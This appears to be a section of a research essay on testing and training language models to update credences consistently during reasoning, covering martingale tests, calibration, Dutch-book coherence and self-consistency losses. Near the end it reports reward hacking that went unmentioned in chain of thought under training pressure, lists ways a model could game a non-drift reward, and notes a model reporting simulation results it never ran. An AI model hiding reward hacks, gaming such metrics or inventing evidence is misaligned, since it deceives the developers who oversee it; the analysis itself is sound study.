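A high correlation also doesn't show that the judge measured the right thing. GPT-4o was told to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", so even the first credence is its own and not that of the model it was judging. For a reader, each step of someone else's reasoning *is* new evidence. Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident throughout and writes a one-sided case for its view. A judge that takes the case at face value will become steadily more confident, although the model's credence never moved. He and colleagues chose to measure expressed confidence partly because users also see only the text. That is a good reason to study how the text affects readers, but measuring expressed confidence is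 a poor way to test whether the model itself updates rationally.

Finally, the slope captures only part of what the condition requires. If every credence rises by 0.1, the changes are perfectly predictable, but the slope is zero and the drift appears only in the intercept, a. A positive slope also doesn't necessarily mean that a model moves further in the direction it already leans. If M is 0.1 and a is −0.1, a credence of 0.6 falls on average to 0.56, which is closer to 0.5.

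### Tests in which data arrive

Most tests of whether language models update as Bayesians supply data and check how far the credences move. In an early example, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the results of 50 tosses of a biased coin, then had each model continue the sequence with invented tosses. The model learns nothing new about the coin from tosses it invents, so its probability of heads should stay the same on average. Most models passed this test over 25 invented tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more of them drifted over 100. Falck and colleagues call this drift *introspective hallucination*, because the model changes its prediction on average using only its own output.

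This test's advantage over the Martingale Score is that it calculates the expectation from the model's own continuations, so it doesn't matter whether the model is right about the coin. It also comes close to pure deliberation, since the model receives no new data after the first 50 tosses. But each invented toss is a sample from the model's predictions, not a step towards an answer, and Falck and colleagues leave chain of thought to later work. Repeating an answer, as in the test in *From Drift to Coherence*, isn't reasoning either.

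Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail such tests but dispute how much it matters. Shuffling the examples in a prompt often changes a model's prediction, which couldn't happen if the model were exactly Bayesian and the order were irrelevant. Suppose the right probability is 0.7, and a model gives 0.6 for half of the orderings and 0.8 for the rest. Its average over orderings is exactly right, and using a single ordering adds only 0.036 bits to its prediction loss on average. For comparison, the loss from predicting a fair coin is 1 bit per toss. After 256 binary outcomes, Qwen2.5-7B was only 0.020 bits worse than the Bayesian prediction.

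This defence doesn't apply to most reasoning, because Chlon and colleagues average only over orderings that leave the task unchanged. An AI can divide a number by 7, 11 and 13 in any order, but the steps of a proof depend on earlier steps, so there is usually no set of shuffled chains to average over.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed 100 coin tosses, one at a time, to seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It compared each prediction with the standard Bayesian formula, which avoids the calibration problem because it gives the right credence at every toss. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. In another task, the models predicted how readers of a Reddit forum would judge a personal conflict. When a model talked with the person who had posted the story, it favoured that person more than when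 it read the same evidence passively. The conversation itself must have shifted the verdict, but the shift could have come from pleasing the user as well as from the model's own thinking.

When data arrive, the usual fault may be overreaction rather than entrenchment. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models choose successive batches of experiments, and used both the Martingale Score and the comparison of movement with uncertainty reduction. They point out that noise makes even a rational agent appear to overreact on either measure, and correct for it. The slopes were still negative at every step, and the credences moved most after the first batch of data. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to data, but their correction does not remove the bias from poor calibration. A model that starts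 out overconfident about the chemistry and then updates faultlessly would also have a negative slope and too much movement.

Other tests do find a bias towards earlier opinions. *DERELAB* (2026) gives models general rules, then exceptions and other updates that may conflict with their earlier conclusions. It finds statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B, which counts against the idea that reasoning generally entrenches a model's opinions. Scale also seems to help. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares models' updates with those their own credences imply, and finds closer agreement in larger models across five families.

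All these tests use Bayes' theorem to judge how far a piece of data should move a credence. A model could pass all of them and still become more confident in its first opinion just by reasoning, without new data. It could also fail them through poor arithmetic, without favouring any opinion.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, come closest to separating thinking from observing. They invented classes of protein and asked models for the probability of each class. The prompt contained everything needed for the answer: the prior probabilities, the rules linking each class to experimental results, and the results themselves. Without reasoning, newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, they came very close to the exact answer.

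Thinking alone accounts for the difference between those two answers. Filbry and colleagues measured how far each answer was from the correct one, but not whether the first predicted the direction of the change. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools sometimes reported the output of simulations it had never run. A chain of thought can thus contain invented evidence, and a model that relied on it would be updating on something false.

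### What a sound test needs

A tester can test pure deliberation by putting everything relevant into the question, as Filbry and colleagues do, and switching off all tools. The questions should have answers that a program can check, such as whether a number is prime, and the numbers should be too large for the model to recall the answer. The tester has to fix the set of questions in advance and include some numbers that aren't prime.

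The tester should elicit the model's credence in the same form twice, first without any reasoning and then after a chain of thought. If the first credence is a stated probability and the final one comes from a forced answer, a slope may reflect only the change of method. The tester should also run several chains for each question and average their final credences, because a single chain can have a large effect on the result.

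Asking for the first credence twice, in separate conversations, removes the bias that noise causes. The tester sorts the questions by one reading and calculates the changes from the other. If the errors in the two readings are independent, a faultless reasoner's slope is then zero on average instead of −0.2. With the variances above, a real slope of 0.10 would appear as 0.08, which is slightly too shallow but has the right sign. Separate conversations matter because a model that can see its first reading may copy it. Filbry and colleagues found that probabilities stated in one conversation were mostly consistent, while those stated in different conversations often contradicted each other.

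The test should also ask the model how likely it thinks particular results are and what its credence would be after each. Asking only for its expected final credence isn't enough, because the model can repeat its present one, as Christiano and colleagues' special-casing estimator does. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.10 that a number is prime. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that no prime up to 13 divides the number, and says that its credence would then be 0.40. If one of those primes does divide the number, the number isn't prime and the credence should be 0. The model's expected later credence is therefore 0.20 × 0.40, or 0.08, which differs from its present 0.10, so it has violated the condition before it starts to reason. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* applies a related check, based on the law of iterated expectation, to models' stated probabilities. If a model's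 answers meet the condition but its credences still drift over many questions, its expectations are wrong or it doesn't update as it said it would.

To find out which, the tester can use the correct answers to calculate separate slopes for the errors in the first and final credences. Entrenchment makes the final credences too extreme in the direction of the first ones. The tester should also report the constant a, to show any general drift towards "prime".

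These tests need many questions. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for the first credences and 0.3 for the changes, the standard error of the slope is about 1.5 divided by the square root of the number of questions. With 100 questions that is 0.15, too large to detect a slope of 0.10 reliably. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 900 questions. Counting every step of a chain as a separate case would make the sample look larger than it is, because steps from the same chain aren't independent.

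Before drawing conclusions about a model, the tester should run the same procedure on a reasoner known to be sound. One example is a program that checks whether a number is prime by dividing it by one prime after another. The program can calculate its credence that the number is prime at each stage from the share of numbers that survive the divisions so far. The tester can then add as much noise to the program's reports as the model's answers contain. If the program's slope differs from zero by more than chance allows, the test is faulty.

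## What to do about a predictable update

Suppose a sound test finds that on questions where a model's first credence is 0.60, its final credence averages 0.70. Once the model knows this, the martingale condition requires it to close the gap, which it could do by starting at 0.70 or by ending at 0.60 on average. Both figures could also be too low, if 80 per cent of the claims are true, or too high, if only half are.

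The model can't work out which figure to trust just by thinking harder, because it would be relying on the same reasoning. It needs a record of how earlier questions turned out.

### Timid at the start or too sure at the end

Suppose the model ends at 0.9 on half of these questions and at 0.5 on the other half. Here are two records it might have:

| | Timid first guess | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
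| First credence | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average final credence | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Share true when it ends at 0.9 | 90% | 75% |
| Share true when it ends at 0.5 | 50% | 45% |
| Share true overall | 70% | 60% |
| Correction | Start at 0.70 | End at 0.75 or 0.45 |

The final credences in the left-hand column are well calibrated, so their average equals the share of claims that are true. The model should start at 0.70.

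In the right-hand column, the first credence was right on average, and the reasoning inflated it. The model should therefore discount its later credence, treating 0.9 as 0.75 and 0.5 as 0.45. This is Briggs's Distorted Reflection, with D equal to 0.15 and 0.05 respectively, except that D comes from the record rather than from the agent's trust in its own thinking.

The later view is still useful after discounting. If 60 per cent of the claims are true, staying at 0.60 gives a Brier score of 0.24, while the discounted final credences score 0.2175. Even the inflated final credences score 0.23, which is better than not reasoning. A tester who compared only Brier scores would therefore trust the inflated credences and tell the model to start at 0.70, which would worsen the score of its initial credences from 0.24 to 0.25. Reasoning can add both information and bias, so the tester has to check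 calibration separately.

Moving to the predicted credence now can also make entrenchment worse. Suppose a model's credences always drift 20 per cent further from 0.5, so that 0.60 becomes 0.62. If the model starts at 0.62 instead, it will drift to 0.644, and if it starts at 0.644, it will drift further still. By the ninth such correction, it will be certain without having learned anything.

In many real drifts, both the starting and final credences will be somewhat wrong. If 65 per cent of the claims are true, the model should start a little higher and end a little lower. Estimating that share takes a fair number of questions. With 100 questions, the standard error is nearly 5 percentage points. With 400, it is about 2.4, which is enough to tell 60 per cent from 70.

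### Arguing the other side

Searching for reasons on only one side makes final credences too extreme, as does a bias in weighing reasons, so a tester can't tell the two apart from the record of outcomes. The tester can separate them by having the model search for reasons on the opposite side.

Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.5 in a claim, and there are ten independent considerations, six that each double the odds on the claim and four that each halve them. If the model looks only for favourable considerations and takes them at face value, it ends at 0.98, and if it does the same with unfavourable ones, it ends at 0.06. The drift changes direction with the search, which suggests that the selective search is causing it. If the model still drifted upward while looking for reasons against the claim, it would probably be dismissing the ones it found. A model that allowed for how it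 searched would end up in about the same place whichever side it argued.

The model should change how it searches for reasons. If it considers all ten, it reaches odds of 4 to 1, or 0.80. Averaging the two one-sided results doesn't work because it gives 0.52. Collecting three reasons on each side doesn't work either, because it always gives 0.50, however many reasons remain. The model should decide in advance how much to examine, not how many reasons to find. Applying a discount could correct the average drift, but it couldn't recover reasons the model never looked for.

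He et al. came close to this test by prompting models to challenge the existing view, and the prompt barely changed the slopes. That is some evidence against one-sided search as the main cause. But they didn't have the models argue only for the opposite view, and a model can comply with such a prompt by adding a sentence of doubt and then reasoning as before.

### When only the wording changes

A model may also just express the same credence more firmly at the end of a text than at the beginning. To check for this, the tester can offer it the same bet before and after it reasons, at a price of 0.65 for a payout of 1 if the claim is true. If its credence has really risen from 0.60 to 0.70, it should refuse the bet the first time and accept it the second. If it refuses both times, the drift is probably in how it states its credence.

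The price has to lie between the two stated credences. At 0.30, for example, a model would buy the bet whichever of the two credences it held. The tester should also word the offer the same way both times, because weaker models respond differently when the same choice is framed as a bet.

If the model's choices don't change, there is no update to correct, and the tester should instead change how he reads the figures. The bets don't show whether the underlying credence is accurate, so he still needs to check it against outcomes.

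The reversed search and the bets work even on questions with no agreed answer, such as those from ChangeMyView, but telling a timid start from entrenchment requires questions that have one. For the rest, the best one can do is make the diagnosis on similar questions that have answers and hope that the model reasons about both in the same way.

### Training early answers to match later ones

Developers could try to train the drift away. *From Drift to Coherence* does this for the drift that appears when a model answers one multiple-choice question repeatedly in the same text. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities took about five repetitions to settle. The drift was smaller when the prompt included a few *seed answers* that the model had given when asked the question separately.

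The paper also introduces a *self-consistency loss*, a training penalty on the gap between the model's prediction for an early answer and its average prediction for a later one. Training holds the later prediction fixed and adjusts only the earlier one. The penalty reduced the drift in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on all three sets of questions.

The accuracy results are more mixed. These are Llama's results on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. The calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and the share of answers it gets right, and the Brier score here adds up the errors on all five options.

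| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 78.0% | 0.107 | 0.345 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0% | 0.127 | 0.643 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 | 0.432 |
| After training, five seeds | 77.0% | 0.067 | 0.330 |

Seeds reduced the drift but raised the calibration error from 0.127 to 0.197. Training then brought it below the error from asking a single direct question. On another set of questions, from the science benchmark AI2-ARC, the trained model had a calibration error of 0.085 with five seeds but 0.194 with one. The untrained model's error was 0.125 when it answered once. The paper therefore warns that less drift doesn't guarantee better calibration.

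The loss moves only the earlier prediction, so it applies the first correction without any check that the model was timid at the start. The second row of the table is a reason to worry, since the settled answers there were much less accurate than the answer to a single question. The long prompt that asked for a list of answers may account for part of that gap. If the later predictions are worse, the loss makes the earlier ones worse too by training them to match.

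### Training against a bookmaker

Other recent work uses Dutch books to measure or train language models, but it concerns the coherence of credences at one time, not changes during reasoning. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 logically related events involving a stock's next-day return, with each event in a separate conversation. They then calculated the largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee per unit staked.

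In one case, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two adjoining ranges of a stock's returns, but 0.8167 to the combined range. A bookmaker who buys a third of a unit on each separate range and sells a third of a unit on the combined range at these prices makes 0.011 units, whatever the stock does.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherence and accuracy are different. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one conversation, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. They suggest using the profit calculation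 as a training reward.

Dragonevskiy (2026) tried a similar approach in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, penalizing a model during training for the profit that a *bounded* bookmaker, who can bet only on small groups of related claims, could guarantee. In the first experiment, the bookmaker bet on claims paired with their negations and on the same claim in two question formats. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, median incoherence on negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003.

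However, half of the four training runs collapsed. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse, both of which pass the bookmaker's test. In one, every credence was 0.5. In the other, the credences were extreme and consistent with one another but no longer tracked which claims were true. Adding a Brier penalty on claims with known answers mostly fixed this. Eight of ten new runs met the stability standard, negation incoherence fell to 0.0015, and accuracy on unseen facts averaged 84.8 per cent, against 83.2 per cent for models trained on the facts alone.

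The Brier penalty alone left the profit from differences between formats at 0.137, while the combination brought it down to 0.041, so the penalty doesn't account for the whole reduction. But low incoherence can mislead even without such training. The untrained 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had a median incoherence near zero on the main measure, yet it was close to certain about almost everything.

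The bets on two formats penalize any difference between two prices for the same claim, so extending them to credences before and after reasoning would be a mistake. They would penalize the AI for lowering its credence that a number is prime from 0.60 to 0 when it finds that 101 divides the number. The martingale condition allows that drop and restricts only the average change over many questions.

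### Rewarding a model for not drifting

He and colleagues mention being Bayesian as one possible target for truth-seeking AI, but doubt that any single measure would be enough. Their score is appealing as a training signal because it can be computed without knowing the right answers, so a developer could apply it to questions of value or to events that haven't happened yet. But it is also hardest to tell whether the training has gone wrong on those questions.

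A model can comply without reasoning any better. The easiest way is never to change its credence. It can also reason as before but repeat its first credence at the end regardless of what it found, or privately work out its final credence before stating its first. If a developer trains on the slope alone, adding noise also works. Suppose a model's first credences have a variance of 0.04 and its real slope is 0.2. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of about 0.09 to the first credences it states brings the measured slope to zero, but leaves its final credences as entrenched as before.

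The Martingale Score relies on a judge that reads the chain of thought, so training on the score would put pressure on what the model writes. The safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports Google's analysis of a small training run, not part of any production model, that put such pressure on a model's reasoning. Mentions of reward hacking (scoring well by a shortcut instead of doing the task) fell by 61 per cent, but signs of hacking rose by 26 per cent, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

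A developer who uses the condition in training therefore has to measure accuracy at both ends. Take numbers near a million, of which 7.2 per cent are prime. Four models could all have an average change of zero:

| What the model does | Brier score of first credence | Brier score of final credence |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0.072 and tests the number properly | 0.067 | 0 |
| Starts at 0.072 and never moves | 0.067 | 0.067 |
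| Starts at 0.072, then picks an answer at random, "prime" 7.2% of the time | 0.067 | 0.134 |
| Works out the answer before giving a first credence | 0 | 0 |

The improvement from first to final score separates the first three models. A model that reasons properly but repeats its first figure looks the same on this measure as one that never changes its credence, so the developer should also offer it bets. The developer can identify the noisy model by its first Brier score, which its random errors worsen by 0.008, and by its inconsistent replies when asked for its first credence twice.

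The model in the last row is perfectly accurate, but its written reasoning no longer shows how it reached its answer. A first credence of 0 or 1 on numbers too large to test without written steps would be a warning that the model had memorized the answer or had worked it out where the developer couldn't see.

Brier scores should come with calibration figures for the first and final credences, broken down by first credence, because a good overall score can hide a bias. The developer should calculate all of these on questions with known answers that were not used in training.

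But if the answers are available, it is simpler to train on the Brier scores of both credences. If the first and final credences are both well calibrated within each group of first credences, there is no average drift between them. The developer can then keep the martingale test out of training and use it as a check, which works better when the model hasn't been trained on it.
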